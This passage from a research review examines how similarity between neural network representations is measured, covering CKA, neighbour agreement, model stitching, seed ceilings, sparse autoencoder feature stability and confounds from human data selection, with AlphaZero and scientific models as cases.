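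Passing the shuffling test rules out only one rival explanation, that the networks have no relationship at all. Two networks that encoded only the brightness of a photograph would pass easily. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to preserve those groups or the threshold will be wrong. The correction sets only the bottom of the scale, so the top needs a separate reference, the seed ceiling, which is the score between networks that differ only in random seed.

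### What survived

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model, using the same 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For unbiased CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For neighbour agreement, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

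All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction weakened the trend with capability but didn't remove the similarity. A correlation of 0.45 also isn't negligible. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are near which, but found little evidence of convergence on a global layout. Even for close neighbours, the networks didn't agree on exact distances. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs scored near 1 before correction and near zero after it.

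Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, and in a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle because there is nothing closer. They kept the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections. With k = 10, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million. As the collection grew, both models found better neighbours, but different ones. For example, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same model of car.

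An agreement of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than the chance floor, which also falls as the collection grows. But identical representations would agree at every scale, and when Koepke and colleagues looked at examples of the surviving matches, most were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed. Collection size also doesn't explain the fall in agreement by itself. Two language models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60 percent of the time at every collection size tested, up to a million. Agreement between vision and language models was also stable when k was kept at 1 percent of the collection.

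Their work also shows why CKA can overstate agreement. They compared it with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. On a standard set of photographs with long captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent as high as agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent as high with RSA. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the three strongest directions of variation carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with those three directions alone and 0.55 with all of them. The weaker directions weren't noise, because models of the same kind agreed on them.

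Neighbour agreement can be too low when each caption is paired with several images. Koepke and colleagues increased the number of images per caption, up to twelve, and neighbour agreement dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA stayed nearly level. An image's nearest neighbours were now other images with the same caption, which had no counterparts in the language model. Experimenters who use this measure should therefore give each input one partner, or count all of its partners as a single item.

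They also checked whether the trend with capability continued in 36 newer language models. It did not continue on reasoning benchmarks, where a line fitted to the 19 older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than their average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued for neighbour agreement, but not for corrected CKA or RSA. The vision models were the same throughout, which may have limited how far agreement could rise.

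### Relations and distances

CKA and neighbour agreement are also hard to compare because they differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while neighbour agreement is local and depends only on which items go together. If a correction removes the agreement found by one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fix this problem.

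They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. They found each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and calculated the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. After the permutation correction, this overlap generally rose with capability, as neighbour agreement did. Across the 204 pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968. You and colleagues concluded that the convergence isn't confined to local neighbourhoods.

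They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D<sub>X</sub> − log D<sub>Y</sub>| / τ),

where D<sub>X</sub> and D<sub>Y</sub> are its rescaled lengths in the two networks and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. At τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent has a weight of 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 it has almost none. Average agreement fell to between 35 and 39 percent of its original level at the first setting and to about 6 percent at the second. Some fall was inevitable, since the same mismatch costs more at a stricter setting. It is more telling that the rise with capability also flattened, for both the local and the global measure.

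The spanning tree depends partly on local neighbourhoods. It always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. Some of the close match between the two measures therefore follows from how they are defined. You et al. also used the original 1,024 items with k = 10, so their results don't answer the objection that such a small collection reveals only coarse structure.

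All three groups find that vision and language models agree well above chance about which things belong together, but much less about finer details of the layout. Gröger and colleagues call this agreement local, You and colleagues call it relational at every scale, and Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. The last description seems best supported, because only Koepke and colleagues varied the size of the collection.

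Coarse agreement may be enough for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The subset claim allows two networks to share the category "car" while one records the car's pose and the other its make. The fall to 0.008 is therefore strong evidence against a single shared representation, but much weaker evidence against shared abstractions. The agreement on categories is not strong evidence for shared abstractions either, because people wrote the captions.

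### Joining two networks

Another way to compare representations is model stitching, a technique from 2015 that, according to *Model Stitching*, measures how interchangeable two representations are. The experimenter takes the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), freezes both, and trains a small, usually linear, layer to connect them. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own, the two representations count as compatible.

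Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be compatible without having learned the same things. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits whatever the background colour, and another to recognise the background colour whatever the digit. They then trained the connecting layer on images in which each digit always had its own colour. The colour network joined successfully to the digit network at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

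Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether, because some shape information might have leaked through the colour network. They gave the sender only patches of plain colour and used a receiver trained only on grey digits. The receiver was 99.0 percent accurate on digits by itself, and 100 percent accurate at sorting ten colours when connected to the colour network. Replacing the sender with ten clusters of random numbers also worked. They also joined a network trained on bird song to one trained on photographs.

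These results make sense because the connecting layer trains on the correct labels, so it only has to map each of ten well-separated clusters to a region the receiver classifies correctly. Success shows that the sender separates the classes, but not which cues it uses. Failure isn't conclusive either, because training may have missed a connection that would have worked.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary stitching taking no account of what each network ignores, and proposes a version that does. It also points out that training the connection to match the labels can be too forgiving, while training it to copy the receiver's activity can be too strict, since later layers may not use all of it. The paper's compromise is to make the combined network reproduce the receiver's internal activity from the join up to its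 second-to-last layer.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, to measure how much the connecting layer has learned by itself. Smith and colleagues' results make clusters of random numbers a sensible second control. If either control does as well as the trained sender, the experiment gives no evidence of shared abstractions.

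### Which measure suits which claim

A symmetric score such as CKA is a poor test of the claim that one network's features are a subset of another's, because it can be nearly the same whether or not the claim is true. If all features are independent and equally strong, a network with 50 features and one with those 50 plus 50 more have a true CKA of 0.71. Two networks with 50 features each, of which they share only 35, have a CKA of 0.70. A one-way measure distinguishes the two cases. In the first, a linear map can recover all of the smaller network's features from the larger network, but only half of the larger network's features from the smaller. In the second, it recovers 70 percent in both directions. Stitching is also directional, so it can test the claim if the connection has to reproduce the receiving network's activity on new inputs and not just the right labels.

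Neither CKA nor neighbour agreement can test the discreteness claim on networks that store several quantities. Suppose one network stores a gear's angular velocity and temperature as two separate numbers, and another stores two mixtures of them, equivalent to rotating the first network's activity by 30 degrees. The rotation changes no distances, so both measures give a perfect score of 1, although only the first network keeps the quantities separate. Systems that can store only one number avoid this problem because there is nothing to rotate, and linear CKA between two such systems is the squared correlation between their stored numbers. Separate abstractions would then appear as a few distinct groups of scores.

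The learnability claim is about particular items, but an overall similarity score barely changes when one item is missing. If one network has 1,000 equally strong features and another has all but one of them, their true CKA is 0.9995. A better test is to train a simple readout for the item, check it on new inputs, and compare it with the same readout trained on a network with random weights.

Researchers can't record a person's concepts as a table of activity, but they can ask which of two pictures is more like a third. The answers give rankings and neighbours, so RSA and neighbour agreement are the natural measures for testing whether people and models share concepts. The set must include enough pictures of each concept being tested. With a thousand varied pictures, comparing the nearest 1 percent to each picture may show whether people and models both group dogs together, but testing whether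 they divide dogs into the same breeds would require many pictures of each breed.

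## Repeating training runs to see what chance alone changes

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer and a network of another design on the same data, and their representations get a similarity score of 0.42. Unrelated networks would score 0.20 under the same procedure, so the two share something. The remaining disagreement could come from chance as well as design, since two transformers trained with different random seeds wouldn't agree perfectly either. With only one network of each design, the researcher can't tell a difference between designs from a difference between runs.

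*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares language models trained with and without a preliminary stage on artificial data, using three seeds for each. The extra stage raised the average score on a set of practical tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. With only one seed, the experimenters could have reported that the stage harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on which seed they used.

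### The seed ceiling

The missing comparison is the seed ceiling, the score between networks that differ only in random seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the same idea when they treated a new seed as the smallest possible change, in order to bound the similarity one could expect after larger changes. With a floor and a ceiling, an experimenter can put any result on a common scale:

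rescaled score = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If two transformers with different seeds score 0.64, the ratio in the example is (0.42 − 0.20) / (0.64 − 0.20) = 0.5, so the two designs have half as much agreement above chance as two runs of one design. A ratio of 0 would mean no agreement beyond chance, and a ratio of 1 would mean that changing the design made no more difference than changing the seed.

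The ceiling has to be computed with the same inputs, measure and search over layers as the observed score. Each design also has its own ceiling. If the transformers score 0.70 with one another and the networks of the other design score 0.58 with one another, the average is 0.64, but it is better to report both figures, because a design whose runs score low with one another will also lower the score in every comparison that includes it.

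A low ceiling makes the rescaled score unreliable. With a floor of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.24 and an observed score of 0.23, the rescaled score is 0.75, although the networks share almost nothing. An error of 0.01 in the ceiling would change it to 0.6 or 1. The raw scores should therefore always appear beside the rescaled one.

### When the measuring tool varies

To compare individual features, researchers usually have to extract them first, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them:

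h ≈ b + z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>F</sub>d<sub>F</sub>.

Here h is the model's activity, b is a constant, d<sub>i</sub> is the direction for feature i, and z<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that feature is active. On any given input, z<sub>i</sub> is zero for most features. The dictionary comes from a separate training run with its own random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two of these autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The two runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the features and between the directions that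 write them back. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30 percent were shared.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

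The comparison used one Llama model with fixed weights, so all of the disagreement came from the autoencoders. The 30 percent overlap therefore doesn't show how many features language models with different seeds share. It does matter for comparing two models, because a 30 percent overlap between their dictionaries may be no lower than the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same model. An experimenter should train at least two autoencoders on each model and use the overlap within each model as the ceiling for comparisons between models.

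### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. This is much higher than 30 percent, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was less strict. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

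Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of switching off a random set of stable features with that of switching off four times as many unstable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Losing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity or its predictions of the next word, while losing the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments and punctuation.

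Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but they span much the same space in each run. A few leading directions taken from one seed's unstable features account for another seed's unstable features almost as well as that seed's own leading directions do. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane but divided it differently in each run, and the features they placed in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

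The evidence is less clear for GPT-2 than for the artificial case. GPT-2's unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, so the spaces they span in different runs would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

A plane without preferred directions is not clear evidence against the discreteness claim, which says that abstractions are separate items. The artificial data contained 20 separate features in that plane, and the autoencoders failed to find them. We would therefore expect an unstable dictionary whether the model has no separate features in some region or has them but the tool can't pick them out.

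### Settings, data and controls

The stable share depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older type had 81 percent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reconstructed the model's activity less accurately. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92 percent of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87 percent in one of 4,096 and 54 percent in one of 32,768, although the largest dictionary also allowed more features to be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied only the number of active features, using the same small Pythia model. With 64 active features per input, 64 percent of the dictionary was stable across three seeds, but with 256, only 3 percent was.

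The overlap between autoencoders' features also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, the share of features with a strict match in the reference was 2 percent after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these smaller sizes, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stabilized. The experiment varied the amount of data and not the seed, but it shows that low overlap can mean the autoencoders needed more training. More data doesn't remove all of the instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues'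 main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

Two controls help establish that the stable features are real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, and no feature passed the 0.7 threshold. They also found that matched features respond to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

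Shared starting weights can inflate the overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching features between adjacent layers of a model depended on that shared seed. Features with similar directions may also have different effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting for how many matched pairs removing either feature changes the model's output in the same way.

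### Relabelled neurons and rotated directions

Networks can also differ in ways that make no difference to what they compute. Consider a layer of neurons that turns an input x into W<sub>2</sub>σ(W<sub>1</sub>x), where W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> are tables of weights and σ is a simple function that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a reordering of the neurons. Then

W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>⊤</sup>σ(PW<sub>1</sub>x) = W<sub>2</sub>σ(W<sub>1</sub>x),

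because the reordering passes through σ and P<sup>⊤</sup> undoes it. What was neuron 10 may now be neuron 700, but the function is the same. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! such relabellings, so an experimenter has to match neurons by what they respond to and not by their position.

Rotation is a similar problem in the parts of a network where no function acts on each coordinate separately. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared stream of activity and adds its output to it. If we rotate the whole stream and adjust every layer to undo the rotation when it reads and apply it when it writes, the predictions stay the same (layers that rescale activity need some extra adjustments). The direction that encodes "plural" can therefore be completely different in two runs. Such rotations don't affect CKA, neighbour agreement or RSA, but any method that compares directions across models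 has to undo them first, usually by finding the rotation that best aligns the two networks' activity on the same inputs.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. An autoencoder trained on one copy generally failed on the others, and in the later layers it did worse than always guessing the average activity. After a single rotation for each pair of models, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variance. McCann concluded that the models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

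Good reconstruction is not enough to show that two models share features. In McCann's smaller test model, the autoencoder also accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activity. Checking whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both models is more informative. For the Pythia models, the correlation between each feature's activity in the two models rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation. Rotation therefore explains an important part of the difference between runs, but much of the difference remains.

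McCann also reports that nearly all dictionary directions in the middle layers match across the models before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Such close matches would be unlikely if the models' representations were randomly rotated relative to each other, because in 512 dimensions the best match among a few thousand random directions would typically be below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same weights and changed little in training, since McCann used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate them.

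### When the model itself varies

*Convergent Learning* (2015), by Yixuan Li and colleagues, compared separately trained image networks. According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary, the networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces but not the same individual directions within them. Gerasimov and colleagues later found something similar for unstable features. In 2020, Tom McCoy and colleagues described copies of BERT, a language model from Google, that did equally well on familiar test questions but generalised differently to new kinds of sentences. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the wider problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual tests don't determine which of many equally accurate solutions a run will reach.

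Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons recur across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the copies and found each neuron's best-correlated partner in every other copy. Their baseline was the neuron's best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other copy's neurons. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, and most of those had clear meanings, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing these neurons clearly worsens predictions, and that over 80 percent of them remain universal at later stages of training. But a low share of recurring neurons is weak evidence that the models have different features, because networks often spread a feature over many neurons.

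One can avoid that problem by comparing the models' behavior. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but the runs often chose different answers to multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is the rescaled score with the ceiling set to 1, so if two runs would agree on 25 percent of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed on 62.5 percent. Two models of different designs with a kappa of 0.45 would therefore have nearly reached the seed ceiling of about 0.5.

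*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of these runs at each model size. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each token is, then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Agreement was high for common words and for function words such as "the", and lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs finished further apart than they had started. The lower agreement on nouns is some evidence against shared concepts in small language models, because nouns name things. The trend with size is more favorable to the hypothesis, and the divergence on rare tokens may reflect how few examples each run had to learn from.

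There is more agreement about the broad organisation of the models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four runs of a small model with strikingly similar large-scale structure, along with some unexplained differences. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads that look back at the previous token appeared at about the same point in training in every seed of Pythia-14M. (An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens a transformer draws on.)

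In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of many small designs and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the least stable layer, near the middle. Attention scores are never negative, so even unrelated heads would have a similarity above zero, and 0.70 may reflect less agreement than it appears to. Heads agreed much more when the training method kept weights small, which means that the seed ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the design.

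### A difference that matters

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the clearest case of runs that differ in substance. Yang and Park trained 278 copies of a small transformer on statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, never with coordinates, so any map had to be learned from the statements. They then briefly trained each copy on the new task of giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training examples for this task, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

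At the end of their original training, all 278 copies had losses within a 5 percent band. On the mixed test, their accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 reached 0.30. Repeating the brief second stage with new seeds changed the results much less, except for copies near the borderline.

Relabelling or rotation is unlikely to explain this, because a model with a rotated map should learn the new task about as well as one with the original map. Yang and Park also trained two poor copies to imitate a good copy's internal representation, which raised the copies' accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the same two copies to imitate the good copy's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. In a related experiment, they supplied the true coordinates to the network and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, so networks of this size can use a good map if they have one.

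A world map is a very natural summary of the distances between cities, but most runs failed to learn one good enough to extend to the new task. This counts against the view that any network will find the natural summary once its training rewards it. It counts less against the learnability claim, which covers only sufficiently general systems, because a six-layer network trained only on city codes is a poor candidate for one. The same experiment with much larger networks would be a better test. Yang and Park also transferred representations between seeds of two Pythia models, and this improved generalisation there too, but it doesn't show how often chance leaves a large model with a poor representation.

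### What seed variation could refute

Agreement between seeds only weakly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the runs share data, design and training method, any of which could explain the agreement. It does count against the view that a network's features are mostly accidents of its particular run.

Disagreement could be more damaging, since these are the most favourable conditions for convergence. The subset claim would be in doubt if the list of distinct features kept growing as runs were added, even among capable networks. Paulo and Belrose plotted the share of features found in only one dictionary as they added autoencoders trained on a single model. With nine autoencoders, the share had fallen to about 35 percent, and the trend suggested that it would level off above zero. An experimenter could compare this curve with one for dictionaries from nine different models,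 after undoing rotations. If the curves coincide, the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. If the curve for different models stays much higher, the models themselves probably differ, although each run may still have learned a different part of one limited set of features.

Repeating training with different random seeds cannot test whether humans and models learn the same abstractions, because even if a hundred runs produced the same features, people might not recognise them. It also can't show whether models would still learn the same features with different training data or a different design.

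### How many runs a comparison needs

Three runs are enough to show that the random seed affects scores, but too few to measure the size of the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the experimenter wants to detect, relative to the spread between seeds. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two designs with a standard test at the 5 percent level, the experimenter needs about 6 runs of each if the difference is twice the standard deviation, 17 if it equals the standard deviation and 64 if it is half the standard deviation. Using the same seeds for both conditions, as in the study of artificial data, can reduce these numbers because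 some of the chance variation cancels out. This helps less when the networks have different designs, because they can share the order of data but not the starting weights.

Each similarity score compares two runs, so scores that share a run are not independent. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each run appears in nine of them, so one odd run affects a fifth of the scores. Uncertainty should therefore be estimated by resampling whole runs rather than individual scores.

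Detecting rare outcomes requires many more runs. If 15 runs in 278 learn a good map, a researcher who trains ten has a 57 percent chance of seeing none, and would need about 54 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Unusual runs can also distort a ceiling. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their ten largest models, both with sudden jumps in loss during training. An experimenter should decide whether to keep such runs before looking at the similarity scores, because it would otherwise be easy to raise the ceiling by dropping them afterwards.

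## Separating a shared world from shared human data

Networks that differ only in random seed train on the same examples, and networks from different companies often train on largely the same web pages. If these networks learn similar abstractions, the cause could be the world the data describe or the people who produced the data. To tell which, an experimenter needs at least one dataset whose selection people had little influence over, or two that people selected in different ways.

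### How people shape a dataset

Captioned photographs reflect many human choices. Camera makers build sensors for the wavelengths that humans can see. Photographers point cameras at things they find interesting and delete the bad shots. Caption writers mention a dog but leave out the wall behind it. The people who assemble the training data then filter it and might drop any picture that doesn't match its caption. Text also reflects human choices, since people write far more about celebrities than about gravel.

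Colour words show how a category can enter a network through human data. The spectrum is continuous, but English speakers divide part of it into "green" and "blue". A network that learns to match images to English captions has to encode that boundary, because the right caption depends on it. Encoding it also helps a language model predict English text. If both networks encode it, they share a category whose boundary comes from English. Russian speakers use separate everyday words for light and dark blue, so Russian captions would add another boundary. Even an image model trained without captions can pick up some of these distinctions if people collected its images with English search terms.

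### Two routes to a shared feature

Let W be the world, H human selection, D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> two datasets, and M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> the models that learn from them. An arrow means that one thing influences another:

- W → D<sub>1</sub> → M<sub>1</sub> and W → D<sub>2</sub> → M<sub>2</sub>
- H → D<sub>1</sub> and H → D<sub>2</sub>
- W → H

If both models have a feature for cats, it may have come from either W or H through both datasets. Human selection can explain the agreement only if it affects both datasets, so an experimenter needs to remove it from only one. The arrow from W to H makes the two routes harder to separate, since people photograph cats partly because the world contains cats.

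People also choose the inputs used to compare the models. If the test pictures are all clear photographs of cats, cars and trees, almost any competent vision network will group the cats together.

A similarity score can't distinguish the two routes. Suppose each model has R<sub>W</sub> shared features that come from the world, R<sub>H</sub> that come from human selection, and U that the other model lacks. If all features are independent and equally strong, the true linear CKA is

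(R<sub>W</sub> + R<sub>H</sub>) / (R<sub>W</sub> + R<sub>H</sub> + U).

Suppose each model has five features from the world, three from selection and two that the other model lacks. The score is 0.8, and it would also be 0.8 with three features from the world and five from selection. If the experimenter rebuilds one dataset under an unrelated selection rule, so that the three features from selection no longer match, the score falls to 0.5. The drop of 0.3 measures how much of the agreement came from selection.

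### Changing what the datasets share

The simplest design is to split one collection in half and train a network on each half. If near-duplicates don't end up in both halves, this rules out memorisation of the same examples as the reason the networks agree. Human selection could still explain the agreement, because the same people chose and captioned both halves. Splitting by website or language would control for this better, since selection habits would differ at least a little between the halves.

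Another approach controls how much the two datasets have in common. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built pairs of inputs from artificial features, some of which appeared in both inputs and some in only one. The networks had to predict a label that depended on a fixed number of these features. The highest CKA between separately trained networks fell as the label depended more on unshared features. They also put the second input through a nonlinear transformation to imitate a difference in format, such as between images and text. Deeper networks could compensate for this transformation when the label depended mostly on shared features, but depth helped much less when it didn't. The formula above suggests this is because extra capacity can't bring the score to 1 if each network needs features that the other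 never sees.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar decline between image and language models when they deleted characters from captions and replaced pixels with noise. This is weaker evidence about training data because they damaged the inputs to already trained models, and the decline may only mean that the models handle garbled text badly.

An experimenter could extend the artificial version to test the effect of human selection directly. They could simulate a world in which some categories affect what happens next, then keep or discard examples according to other categories that affect nothing. If networks agreed only on the first kind, selection would look like a minor confound. If they agreed equally on both, agreement between models trained on human data would be weak evidence about the world.

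A negative control uses networks whose training data have as little as possible in common. One network might learn from photographs and the other from computer-generated textures that contain no objects, and the experimenter would then compare them on the same photographs. Any agreement between them must come from network design, training method or simple properties of the test pictures, such as brightness. Agreement between two networks trained on photographs is interesting only to the extent that it exceeds this level. Shuffling the test pairs doesn't provide the same control, because it doesn't change the training data.

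### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never trained on human games, so it can't have picked up its concepts by imitating people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) searches the system's network for concepts that human players use.

They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to each chess position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions for material, mobility, king safety and similar qualities. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained a linear readout to predict each concept from the network's activity. For concepts with continuous values, they used 100,000 positions for training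 and 30,000 for the final test. They repeated this for every layer at many points during the network's million training steps.

As one control, they trained the same readout on the raw board, and found that many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity. As another, they trained readouts to predict random numbers, to check that the method couldn't fit arbitrary targets. The readouts for real concepts were usually imperfect, so AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with the human concepts but doesn't match them exactly. Many of the concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, and a second training run developed them in much the same way.

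This is good evidence against the view that networks have human concepts only because they copy human data. But people still invented the rules of chess and gave AlphaZero a board with a separate channel for each type of piece, so it didn't have to learn that pieces exist. They also defined the concepts and took the test positions from games whose players were already using those concepts. AlphaZero and human players also share the goal of winning, and Harwood would expect similar goals to produce similar abstractions.

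Readouts for human concepts can't detect concepts that AlphaZero has learned and people haven't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and extracted new concepts from the network without specifying them in advance. It then tested whether people can understand and apply these concepts by having four top grandmasters study example positions.

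The subset claim allows AlphaZero to have concepts that people lack, so neither its new features nor its imperfect match with human concepts contradicts that claim. The learnability claim makes a firmer prediction, that strong players can acquire the new concepts once these matter to them. Whether grandmasters can learn them is therefore a better test of the hypothesis than the gap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones.

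### Molecules and materials

Models of matter seem to offer a way around human description, because people don't write captions for atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, others took text strings that list a molecule's atoms and bonds, and others took protein sequences. The comparison also included general language models.

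On small molecules, models that read strings agreed substantially with models that read atomic positions, and their neighbour-based scores were higher than the highest reported between vision and language models. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one. Edamadaka and colleagues took these results as a sign that models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

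Their other results point to the training data. On materials like those in training, models trained on the same dataset agreed more than models of the same design. For example, an eSEN model was closer to a model of a different design trained on the same data than to another eSEN model trained on different data. This complicates the trend with accuracy, because the best model was trained on the collection that supplied the test materials. Other models trained on that collection could be both more accurate on the test and more similar to the best model for that reason alone.

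On large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly but represented very similar information, and their representations now clustered by architecture. Like the agreement between untrained transformers, this similarity reflects little learned knowledge.

Human choices also remain in the data. Chemists and materials scientists decided which structures to simulate. Most of the energies came from density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave, and researchers chose which version to use. The text strings describe molecules in terms of bonds, which chemists use to summarize molecular structure. Two models could therefore agree because they learned the same approximation or the same notation. The best check would be to train models on energies from different approximations and compare the models with laboratory measurements.

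Edamadaka and colleagues found that models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as similar to each other as the best pairs of string and atomic models were on small molecules. One possible reason is that many proteins are related by descent. Common descent is a fact about the world, but a network could use it to group proteins by family without learning much about how they fold.

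### Galaxies through different instruments

Telescopes record light from objects that nobody arranged. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave galaxy data to eleven families of models. Only two had been trained mainly on astronomical data, AstroPTv2 on telescope images and Specformer on spectra, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. The others had been trained mostly on everyday images, video or text.

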